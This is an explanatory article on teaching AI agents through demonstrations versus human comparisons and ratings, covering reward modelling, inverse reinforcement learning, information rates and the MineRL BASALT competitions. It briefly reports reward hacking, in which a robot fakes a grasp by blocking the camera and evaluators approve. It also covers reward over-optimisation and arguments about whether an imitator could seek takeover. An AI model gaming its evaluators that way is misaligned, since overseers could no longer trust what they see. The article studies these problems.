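# Interactive feedback and demonstrations as ways to teach AI agents what people want

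## How agents learn from demonstrations and from judgments

A person can teach an artificial agent what people want it to do through demonstrations and interactive feedback. A demonstration is a sequence of observations and actions recorded while a person, the demonstrator, performs the task. Interactive feedback consists of judgments of the agent's own behaviour, given during training by a person called the evaluator. The same person may fill both roles. Engineers have trained driving systems on demonstrations since the 1980s. Judgments became prominent later, largely through language models. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that "reinforcement learning from human feedback" now often means learning only from comparisons between two outputs.

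Advocates of feedback argue that it is more practical than demonstrations because the agent can choose its questions, judging how well a task was done is easier than doing it, and the evaluator need not be an expert. Assessing these claims requires some knowledge of how each method works.

Both methods address the same problem, which is that many tasks, unlike video games, have no score that anyone can write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Any score would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function would work. If the designer simply rewarded the robot for every object that disappears from the table top, it could get the highest score by sweeping the crockery onto the floor.

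Suppose a household robot, the agent, has to clear a dinner table. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image and the positions of its joints, and takes an action, such as closing its gripper. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible action given the observation. The whole sequence of observations and actions, from the first plate to the last, is a trajectory. A reward is a number attached to each step, and reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy by trial and error to maximize the total reward along its trajectories. In textbook reinforcement learning, the rewards come from the environment. A dining room provides none, so the designer must either obtain a reward from a person or train the robot without one.

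### Learning from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning needs no reward. The demonstrator clears the table, perhaps by steering the robot's arm by remote control, and the recording yields a long list of observations, each with the action that the demonstrator took. A supervised learning algorithm then fits the policy to these pairs, much as it would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs. The usual loss, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe as ubiquitous in practice, is the negative log-probability of the demonstrator's actions:

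$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid o_t^i)$$

Here *i* runs over the demonstrations and *t* over the steps in each, and π(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to action *a* after observation *o*. A step adds about 0.11 to the loss if the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gives that action 10%. Minimising the sum makes the recorded actions likely. Language models train on the same loss, with the next piece of text as the action. The robot does not need to move during training. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) illustrate this strength with a quadrotor in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. Its builders mounted cameras on a hiker, labelled the images with the direction in which the hiker walked, and trained a network that could then fly the quadrotor down a forest trail. A cloned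 policy maps situations to actions, fitted to the situations that the demonstrator happened to meet, and has no representation of the demonstrator's purpose.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy on that reward. The designer might assume that the reward for clearing a table is a weighted sum of a few features, such as plates in the sink, breakages, spills and seconds elapsed. The algorithm starts from a guess at the weights, trains a policy on them, compares that policy's trajectories with the demonstrator's, adjusts the weights and repeats until the two agree. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out a version in which they agree when the policy produces the same expected feature totals as the demonstrator. This takes a lot of computation because every round contains a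 full reinforcement learning problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts Ng and Russell's argument from 2000 for learning a reward, which is that a reward is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. A short description is more likely to carry over to a different kitchen. However, demonstrations alone never determine which reward is right. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, including the demonstrator's, and that rescaling any reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Every working method therefore adds an assumption. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two kinds of method. Maximum-entropy methods assume that a trajectory becomes more probable as its total reward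 rises, while Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over all the candidate rewards, which requires choosing a sensible prior.

### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning with deep networks may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so paying an evaluator to reward the robot by hand at every step would be too expensive. Instead, researchers train a second network, the reward model, on a modest number of human judgments and use it to score everything else. The most common kind of judgment is a comparison, in which the evaluator decides which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Christiano and colleagues applied the procedure below to Atari games and simulated robots.

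The policy acts for a while, and the algorithm cuts short clips from its trajectories, each one to two seconds long in that study. The evaluator sees two clips and marks one as better, marks them as equally good, or says that they cannot be compared. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the algorithm discards pairs that the evaluator could not compare.

Next comes the reward model, which assigns a number to each observation and action. Adding up those numbers over a clip gives its summed reward, R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo system for rating chess players, turns the two sums into a probability that the evaluator prefers clip 1:

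$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Suppose the robot carries a glass to the sink in one clip and nudges a plate around the table in the other, and the reward model currently gives the clips summed rewards of 2 and 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers the glass clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Training compares this prediction with the evaluator's actual answer using the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. The loss is 0.31 if the evaluator prefers the glass clip and 1.31 if the evaluator prefers the plate clip. In the second case, the next update moves the two sums closer together and may reverse their order.

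Evaluators sometimes press the wrong button even when the better clip is obvious. Under the plain formula, a wrong answer on a pair whose reward sums differ by 10 would produce a loss of about 10 and change the reward model a lot. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which caps the loss from such a mistake at about 3.

Last, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted reward as if the environment had supplied it. As the policy improves, it behaves in new ways, which supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats. In practice, the three processes run at the same time.

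Like demonstrations, comparisons don't fully determine the reward. Only the difference between R₁ and R₂ enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every step of two equally long clips changes no prediction. A more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much better one option is than the other. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, repeat an example from Casper and colleagues: option A is always worth 1, while option B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the other 60%. An evaluator who sees one outcome of each will prefer A 60% of the time. A reward model that must score the options without knowing B's outcome therefore ranks A higher, although B is worth 4 on average. But Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

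Reward learning from comparisons and inverse reinforcement learning are closer relatives than this account may suggest. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as evidence from a choice. The person picks one trajectory from a set of options, and the probability of each pick is

$$P(\text{pick } \xi) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta r(\xi')}}$$

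where r(ξ) is the total reward of trajectory ξ, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. With two clips in the set and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With every trajectory that the demonstrator might have performed in the set, it becomes a model of demonstrations. The practical difference lies in who knows the set. An evaluator has both options on the screen. A demonstrator's options exist only by assumption, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can spoil the inference. If the remote-controlled arm was too stiff to move quickly, for instance, a learner that wrongly counts fast trajectories among the options will conclude that the demonstrator likes to take things slowly.

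### Three choices behind one phrase

Choosing between feedback and demonstrations involves three decisions that a designer can make separately: whether the person supplies actions or judgments, whether they do so before or during training, and who chooses the situations they respond to.

Metz and colleagues, who sort human input along nine dimensions, distinguish instructing, where a person shows the agent what to do, from evaluating, where a person only judges how good something was. They also note that an evaluator responds to behaviour that has occurred, while a demonstrator has to come up with behaviour that the agent has never shown.

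People can give demonstrations and judgments either before or during training. Ji and colleagues say that every type of feedback can be given interactively, and they count demonstrations as feedback. For example, an expert can watch a half-trained robot and name the right action in each state it reaches. Comparisons can also all be collected before training begins. Christiano and colleagues tried this with synthetic labels, which are answers from a program that knows the true score, and the results were poor. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. They attribute this to the policy drifting into behaviour unlike anything in the early clips, for which the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

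In ordinary behavioural cloning, the demonstrator's own conduct determines which situations the data covers. A competent person seldom drops a glass, so the record contains little about what to do once one has fallen. When the clips come from the policy being trained (on-policy data), they show the situations the robot gets itself into, including broken glass. The learner can also make active queries, which are questions it picks because it expects the answers to be informative. Christiano and colleagues did this by training several reward models and asking about the pairs of clips on which their predictions diverged most. Alternatively, the evaluator may decide when to give feedback, in which case silence may mean approval.

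Other common forms of human input fall at different points on these axes. With scalar ratings, a person scores single actions or stretches of behaviour, often by pressing a button for good or bad while the robot works. Zhang and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement over what such a button press means. Some algorithms treat it as the reward for that one step. TAMER (2009) treats it as a judgment of the action and everything likely to follow from it, while COACH (2017) treats it as a judgment of the action compared with what the agent usually does. In a correction, such as pushing the robot's arm off its course, the person supplies an action, but the robot's behaviour has created the situation. In an intervention, the person stops the robot, for example by blocking it from tipping a pan of hot oil. Metz and colleagues classify interventions as a binary signal, and Jeon and colleagues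 interpret switching the robot off as a comparison in which the person prefers that the robot stop rather than do whatever it was about to do.

| Form of input | What the person supplies | When | Who chooses the situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for behavioural cloning | Actions | Before training | The demonstrator |
| Expert actions for states the agent reaches | Actions | During training | The policy in training |
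| Comparisons from a fixed dataset | Judgments | Before training | Whoever assembled the clips |
| Comparisons in the training loop | Judgments | During training | The policy in training, sometimes with active queries |
| Scalar ratings | Judgments | Usually during training | The policy in training; the evaluator may pick the moment |
| Corrections | Actions | Usually during training | The policy in training; the person picks the moment |
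| Interventions | A yes-or-no judgment | Usually during training | The policy in training; the person picks the moment |

An experiment that tests recorded demonstrations against comparisons collected during training changes three things at once: the kind of information, when it arrives, and which situations it covers. If the comparisons produce better results, the reason may be that judgments are the better kind of information, that any information helps more when it arrives during training, or that the agent's own mistakes are the most useful situations to ask about. Separating these explanations requires experiments that vary one factor and hold the other two fixed.

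## The case for interactive feedback

Most advocates of interactive feedback defend all three choices together: the person gives judgments, gives them during training, and gives them on behaviour the agent has produced. Christiano and colleagues made this case in 2017 with Atari games and simulated robots. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) extended it into a research programme at DeepMind whose eventual targets included software engineering and running a business. Erdem Bıyık, a roboticist at Stanford and later at the University of Southern California, has argued for a version of it for physical robots in a series of works up to 2025.

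Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Non-experts had to be able to teach with it, and it had to scale to large problems while using little of the person's time. Earlier researchers had trained agents on human judgments, but on much simpler tasks.

Advocates of interactive feedback give three reasons to expect it to work better than demonstrations. The reasons are separate enough that one could be wrong without weakening the other two.

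### The learner can ask about what it is uncertain of

One argument for interactive feedback is that a person's limited time should go further if the learner chooses what to ask. Nobody can demonstrate a task in every situation the agent will meet, so demonstrations will leave some gaps. A learner that tracks its own uncertainty can estimate where those gaps are, while the demonstrator can only guess.

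In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) illustrate the premise with an autonomous car whose owner demonstrates how to merge in front of a few vehicles. The car later meets an aggressive driver unlike any in the demonstrations, copies what it was shown as closely as it can, and crashes. As they put it, the robot is passive during a demonstration, and it cannot probe the cases the demonstrator left out.

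Suppose the car has to learn how fast its owner would like it to merge, and all speeds from 20 to 30 mph seem equally likely. It could ask whether the owner would prefer 22 or 28. If the owner always picks the speed nearer their ideal, the answer shows whether that ideal is below or above 25. Three questions that each halve the remaining range would shrink it from 10 mph to 1.25. Asking about 24.9 and 25.1 would divide the range at the same point as the first question, so a learner that assumed perfect answers would rate the two questions equally. But no driver could feel the difference between those speeds, so the answer would be close to random. Bıyık and colleagues therefore give the learner a model of what people can tell apart, and it looks for questions that are both informative and easy to answer.

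Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, base the same argument on the limits of human attention. A user guiding a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee may keep it well clear of a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. Requesting another demonstration hands the problem back to someone who has already struggled with it. Their robot instead keeps the demonstrations, works out from them which features the user neglected, and asks questions to fill those gaps. In this example, it shows two trajectories that differ in their distance from the person and tells the user to attend to that distance when choosing.

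In his doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) concedes that comparisons provide less information than demonstrations. A demonstration supplies an action at every time step, whereas a comparison supplies at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He warns that a robot learning from comparisons alone may need enormous amounts of data, and his remedy is to actively choose which comparisons to ask for. This won't help if the selection rule is poor, and the rule that Christiano and colleagues used made performance worse on some tasks.

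### Judging is easier than performing

Leike and colleagues base their argument on the credit assignment problem in reinforcement learning, which is working out which past actions caused an outcome. Suppose the household robot drops a plate at the end of a run. The cause might be a weak grip, a hurried turn or a badly balanced stack from half a minute before. A demonstrator must already have solved this problem, because behavioural cloning treats every recorded action as correct. An evaluator only has to see that the run with the broken plate was worse. The reinforcement learning algorithm then tries variations until it finds actions that leave the plates whole. Leike and colleagues say this moves the burden of credit assignment from the user to the agent.

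They claim this advantage for only some kinds of feedback. They group TAMER- and COACH-style scalar ratings with demonstrations, because both require the person to know roughly what good behaviour is. Their argument supports judging outcomes, and an evaluator who judges individual actions instead loses most of the benefit.

The case for interactive feedback rests on a stated assumption that, for many tasks people want done, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" could refer to the labour, effort or number of insights required. It could also mean something similar to what it means in computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem takes. One example is the search for a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once. Given a proposed route through 20 towns, a person can confirm in 20 steps that each leg follows a real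 road and that no town appears twice. Finding a route by trying every order might mean going through some 60 quadrillion of them. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all problems of this type nearly as quickly as a person can check a solution. The analogy makes it plausible that such a gap is common, but it measures steps of computation, and experiments are needed to show how hard people find it to judge a robot.

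Leike and colleagues make an exception to the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing it for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as answering a yes-or-no question. If an agent reports that a bridge will carry a given load, an engineer needs the same knowledge to check the answer as to produce it. They think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than devising one.

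They also describe outcomes that unaided people can't judge, such as a stretch of machine code, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take years to appear. For these, they propose training assistants on simpler tasks to help the evaluator. An assistant might summarise a novel's plot, for example, so that the evaluator can score an agent that writes novels. They leave open whether the assistants' errors would accumulate from one round to the next.

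### The agent can surpass its teacher

If evaluators don't have to know how to perform a task, the agent may become better at it than they are. Leike and colleagues point out that a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it imitates. They say that when cloned policies do better, it is typically because they carry out human sequences of actions faster and more consistently. A reward model can score behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, and reinforcement learning can then search for behaviour that scores higher.

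They also doubt imitation because its data has to come from experts, who may be expensive. Much of what makes an expert good may also barely show in the recorded actions, as when someone solves a problem by noticing that it resembles one in another field. They still call imitation a strong alternative to their own programme, but they don't expect it to stay competitive in the long run.

They hope for results like Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which, in their words, "no human would have recommended". AlphaGo was rewarded for winning the game, so no evaluator had to approve the move. A person scoring individual moves would probably have given it a low score. An agent can therefore surpass its teacher only where the teacher can tell a good outcome from a bad one without following how the agent reached it.

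Evaluators need to understand what good performance looks like, even if, as the advocates argue, they don't need to be able to perform the task themselves. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's own announcement of the 2017 work, acknowledges the damage that misunderstanding can do. In one trial, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

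### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Each task had a true score, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. In the games, they blacked out the on-screen score. They also didn't tell the agent when a game had ended or a robot had fallen over, because an early ending is a clue to the goal.

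Most of the evaluators were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into the situation. The average answer took three to five seconds. The researchers collected 700 human answers for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. A quarter of the robotics comparisons showed an untrained policy, and the researchers asked for comparisons less often as training went on.

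In an Atari game, the evaluators saw only about half a percent of what the agent did. They were shown 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps, while each agent trained for 50 million. This is consistent with the paper's figure of under 1%.

On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agents close to the performance of reinforcement learning on the true score, though training was less stable. The Atari results were more mixed. The best was on the racing game Enduro, where an agent that acts at random hardly ever overtakes another car and so gets almost no reward to learn from. The contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers did better than one that the same algorithm had trained on the true score. On SpaceInvaders and Breakout, the method improved the agent substantially but never matched ordinary reinforcement learning,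 even with synthetic labels. On Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) was more negative, reporting that the method "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert and Breakout and that it would need fewer comparisons before anyone could use it on real-world problems.

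The Enduro result fits the credit assignment argument less well than it first appears. A clip of under two seconds seldom shows an outcome. The contractors rewarded the car for catching up with the one in front, which told the agent which behaviour leads to success. Under the argument, the algorithm is supposed to do that part of the work. The contractors could do it because anyone can see that catching up comes before overtaking. On a task where the useful intermediate steps are hard to recognise, evaluators would have to judge longer stretches of behaviour or understand the task better.

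These results call for caution for other reasons too. Each result based on human answers comes from a single training run, while the curves they are compared with average three or five runs. The contractors also had detailed guidance. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot moved further to the right, and to break ties by height. Because the researchers had already put the goal into words, these tasks tested whether comparisons alone could teach the agent a known goal.

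The backflip is better evidence for the central claim, because the task had no existing score. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Demonstrating this would be close to impossible, because the simulated robots take between 10 and 40 actions a second, each a set of forces on the joints, and nobody has practice at steering a one-legged body through the air. A scoring rule was also hard to write. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours on one, and the resulting robot flipped less elegantly. Christiano and colleagues also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged simulated robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars. However, the researchers made all of these comparisons themselves, and contractors taught only tasks that already had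 a score.

Christiano and colleagues also compared the cost of human labour with that of computing. Five hours of answers at the US minimum wage cost about $36, and a day's training for an Atari agent on a rented machine cost about $25. They concluded that they had little left to gain by reducing the number of questions, since labour no longer cost much more than computing. But the labour would have cost $500 if the judgments had required a specialist at $100 an hour, and the training was cheap only because it took place in simulation. According to OpenAI, the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated experience, which a computer can run much faster than real time. A physical robot would have had to practise for the full 70 hours.

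### Robots that are hard to operate

Bıyık's argument is about physical machines of that kind, and he emphasises the faults of demonstrations more than the ease of judging. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator behaves almost optimally, but Bıyık argues that people teaching robots rarely do.

The simplest reason to use interactive feedback is that robots can be hard to control, which makes good demonstrations hard to give. A robot arm may have seven joints, and a person who moves it by remote control or by hand has to coordinate all of them. The resulting trajectory reflects the difficulty of the controls as well as what the person wants, and a learner that treats it as near-optimal will build the clumsiness into the reward. Comparisons avoid this problem because the robot generates both trajectories and the person only has to choose between them.

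Demonstrations can mislead even when the controls are easy to use. In *Efficient Robot Learning via Interaction with Humans*, Bıyık (2025) cites work by Basu and colleagues (2017) suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that accurately copied such a person, even a highly skilled driver, would be too aggressive for them. Bıyık also cites his own work with Kwon and others, in which people facing risky situations were consistently too cautious or too daring, depending on what they stood to win or lose. More demonstrations from the same person would repeat the same bias. For this reason, he calls demonstrations unreliable in a surprising number of domains, including driving, which most people think they do reasonably well.

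The argument from driving applies only where people want a machine to behave differently from how they behave themselves. It also assumes that people's choices between two trajectories show what they want more accurately than their driving does. Someone watching a car merge on a screen is in no danger or hurry, and might want a different level of caution if they were a passenger in the car.

Bıyık's case also rests partly on the effort that demonstrations take. Robot makers now train general-purpose policies on very large datasets and then adapt them to each new task. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, he writes that this adaptation usually takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations per task, mostly by remote control, which few households could provide. Picking the better of two trajectories is often easier than guiding the arm through the whole task, but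 he accepts that comparisons may require so many more rounds of interaction that they too become impractical for ordinary users. He also observes that people don't naturally teach one another by comparisons. They talk, or they do the task while the learner watches. He objects to demonstrations that require an expert to control the robot, and his recent work includes a method that learns instead from a video of a person's own hand.

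### What the position has to show

The advocates are right about active queries only if an hour spent answering well-chosen questions teaches the agent more than an hour spent demonstrating, even though each answer provides at most one bit. It isn't enough for those questions to beat random ones. The hour of answering also has to include the time people spend watching clips and deciding.

Judgments have to be accurate as well as easy. The people who watched the grasping robot found it easy to judge but judged it wrongly. The relevant test would have the same people both demonstrate and judge the same task, and would measure the quality of the resulting agents and the effort each method took. It would have to include tasks that people can perform reasonably well, since tasks that are hard to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot, favour judging.

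When an agent surpasses its evaluators, the reward model must also stay accurate for behaviour better than any it has scored before. Otherwise the reward model's score keeps rising while the agent's true performance falls, a problem called reward over-optimisation. Leike and colleagues call this possibly the greatest weakness of their approach, and they leave open whether better reward models can prevent it in practice.

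Finally, the benefit has to come from the judgments themselves, not from their timing or the situations they covered. Christiano and colleagues never compared their agents with agents that had learned from demonstrations, so their results can't show whether it does.

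## The case for demonstrations

A demonstration conveys much more information than a comparison, as Bıyık concedes. Supporters of demonstrations also argue that a beginner agent does little that is worth evaluating, that cloning is far easier to run than learning from feedback, and that a policy that only imitates is less dangerous than one that searches for a high score.

### How much a person can convey in an hour

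The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds for each comparison. If every answer supplied a full bit, they would supply between 720 and 1,200 bits an hour. Real answers usually supply less; one that the reward model can already predict with 90% confidence supplies about 0.47 bits on average. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the rate at only a few hundred bits an hour.

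Someone playing an Atari game produces data much faster. The controls allow up to 18 actions, so one action can carry up to log₂ 18, or 4.17, bits. In the setup that Ibarz and colleagues used, 25 steps of play last about 1.7 seconds, which is just under 15 actions a second. An hour of play could therefore carry up to

$$4.17 \times \frac{25}{1.7} \times 3600 \approx 220{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

This is roughly 180 to 300 times as much as an hour of comparisons.

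But that figure is too high, because it treats every action as an independent choice among 18 equally likely options. A player who is pushing the joystick left usually keeps pushing left for a while. If a player repeats the previous action 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 17 at random, each action carries about 0.88 bits, and the hourly total drops to about 46,000. Actions are even more predictable given what is happening on the screen. Context also makes speech more predictable. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates that conversational English carries about 13 bits a second for a listener who has followed the conversation so far, compared with an earlier estimate of 39 that ignored context.

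Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second, or 36,000 an hour. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key to press, and not small variations in how the finger moves. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which matters a good deal when someone is steering a robot arm. Even at 10 bits a second, a demonstrator would convey 30 to 50 times as much information as an evaluator.

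Even this overstates the advantage, because much of what a demonstration conveys is unrelated to what the person wants. If a player always goes round obstacles on the left, a cloned policy will learn the habit, even though the player might be just as happy going right. An answer to a comparison is short, but it is about which behaviour is better. When Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations to comparisons, they typically needed half as much human time to reach the same performance, which is a worthwhile saving but far less than thirtyfold.

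### What a beginner can show an evaluator

An evaluator can only rank behaviour that the agent has produced. Early in training, the household robot moves its arm almost at random, and the evaluator sees two clips in which it fails to touch a plate. Calling them equal teaches the reward model almost nothing, and picking one because of an accidental difference may teach it something false. Ibarz and colleagues argue that if random exploration covers too few situations, the clips will all look alike and the evaluator can convey little.

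More questions don't necessarily help. Suppose a robot must make eight correct choices in a row, each from four options, to reach the first plate. If it chooses at random, it will succeed about once in 65,536 attempts, so the evaluator may never see a success to approve. A single demonstration shows the robot the whole route. Ibarz and colleagues found that comparisons alone produced no progress in two Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

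The problem is less serious if an evaluator can recognise partial progress, as the contractors did on Enduro, or if the agent starts out competent. But that competence often comes from imitation, as it does for a language model that has learned to predict human writing.

Demonstrations contain few mistakes for an agent to learn from, but an agent that can't yet do anything learns more from examples of success than from examples of failure.

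### Training without a reward

Cloning also has fewer parts that can go wrong, because it needs no reward model, no reinforcement learning and no practice in the environment. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, co-organised a Minecraft competition that gave entrants a cloning program, which he described as fairly straightforward. It trained in a couple of hours on a single graphics processor. He guessed that GAIL, an imitation method in which the agent also practises, would take a day or two.

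Learning from comparisons requires a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm to work together while both are changing. One small difficulty is that comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward, yet Ibarz and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to it. They had to rescale the reward model's output every 100,000 steps, to a spread they had found by trial and error. Cloning a policy from demonstrations avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reward. On a physical robot, it also avoids the hours of practice in which an untrained arm might break things.

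These savings are in computing and engineering. The demonstrator may still have to record the task for many hours.

### Imitation as a safety measure

A policy that maximises a learned reward will exploit the reward model's mistakes if it can find them. The robot that faked a grasp by putting its hand between the camera and the object learned to do so because evaluators' approval reinforced it. A policy that copies someone picking up objects has no score to exploit, so nothing in its training pushes it towards faking a grasp.

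Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 experiments, describes the appeal of imitation in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. A "copycat" predicts what its user would do and does it. Ideally, it never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would. He calls this way of ruling out catastrophe exceptionally simple and robust.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind defend imitation learning for very advanced systems. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human. Since training pushes the system to be indistinguishable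 from a human, they think anyone who predicts this outcome needs an unusually careful argument.

Cohen and Hutter examine six such arguments, most of which involve a part of the imitator that acquires a goal of its own. In the version they take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an excellent predictor has to choose what to attend to. The part that makes those choices pursues accurate prediction as a goal, and taking control of humanity would help with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world. Engineers build computers so that running a program has no stray physical effects, so until the computation finishes, the part's choices have visibly changed only the computation itself. A model that covers only the computation fits all this experience and is simpler than one that includes a way of acting on the Earth, so a system that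 favours simple explanations should settle on it. This makes the takeover story less plausible, but it depends on what counts as simple for a very large network, which is hard to check.

Christiano rejects the copycat for a different reason, which is that machines and people have different abilities. He imagines a person who stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock them over just as the person does.

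Let *f* be the share of attempts in which the robot knocks the pile over. The robot can't match the person's quick successes, and the person never stacks slowly, so the probability that both do the same thing in a given attempt is

$$0.05 \times f$$

This is highest, at 5%, when the robot fails every time. Failing every time is also best by KL divergence, a common measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Measured from the robot's behaviour to the person's, the divergence is about 3 if the robot always fails, but infinite if it ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. The "best" imitation is therefore useless, since the user wants a slow success, which no recording contains.

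The robot that always fails still does nothing the person wouldn't do, so the example counts more directly against the usefulness of imitation than against its safety. But Christiano expects more generally that most realistic systems will be unable to copy people exactly in any rich domain. What they do will then depend on how they approximate human behavior, and nobody can promise that they will do only what their users would do. Small errors can also build up over a long task. Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns an imitator good enough to pass for human, so it gives little reassurance about one that falls well short.

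Christiano suggests returning to maximisation, either by inferring a reward from the person's behaviour or by having someone score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He calls this sensible, and the only response that researchers really understood at the time. But it brings back the search for high scores that imitation was supposed to avoid.

### The MineRL BASALT competitions

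The MineRL BASALT competitions, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, let researchers try both kinds of data on the same problems. The agents played Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. They had four tasks, none of which came with a score: find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen animals beside a village house, and build a new house in the style of the village.

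The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task. Shah told the podcast TalkRL that teams could also use comparisons, corrections or active queries, or even write a reward by hand. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the original proposal, allowed any feedback that contractors who knew Minecraft could give after less than half an hour of instruction. To rank the entries, human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better agent. A rating system turned these choices into scores, which the organisers normalised within each year.

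| Entry | What it relied on | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: KAIROS | Scripts, labelled images and a cloned navigation policy | 0.67 |
| 2021: obsidian | Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations | 0.61 |
| 2021: NotYourRL | Imitation of the demonstrations | 0.55 |
| 2021: organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.21 |
| 2022: GoUp | Scripts, image detectors and a cloned movement policy | 0.73 |
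| 2022: UniTeam | Copying actions from similar moments in the demonstrations | 0.13 |
| 2022: voggite | An improved form of behavioural cloning | 0.06 |
| 2022: organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.32 |
| 2022: KAIROS | Demonstrations and comparisons together | −0.36 |
| 2022: KABasalt | Imitation followed by reward modelling from comparisons | −0.38 |

In the first year, plain cloning came eighth out of eleven. However, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that none of the top teams used human feedback during training. The KAIROS team combined a cloned navigation policy with hand-written routines and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. The obsidian team did almost as well with far less engineering. Their agent used both the demonstrations and its own practice in the game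 to learn a function that estimates the long-term value of each action, which implies both a reward and a policy. The agent also had a memory, which helped it stay near its waterfall and end the task instead of wandering off.

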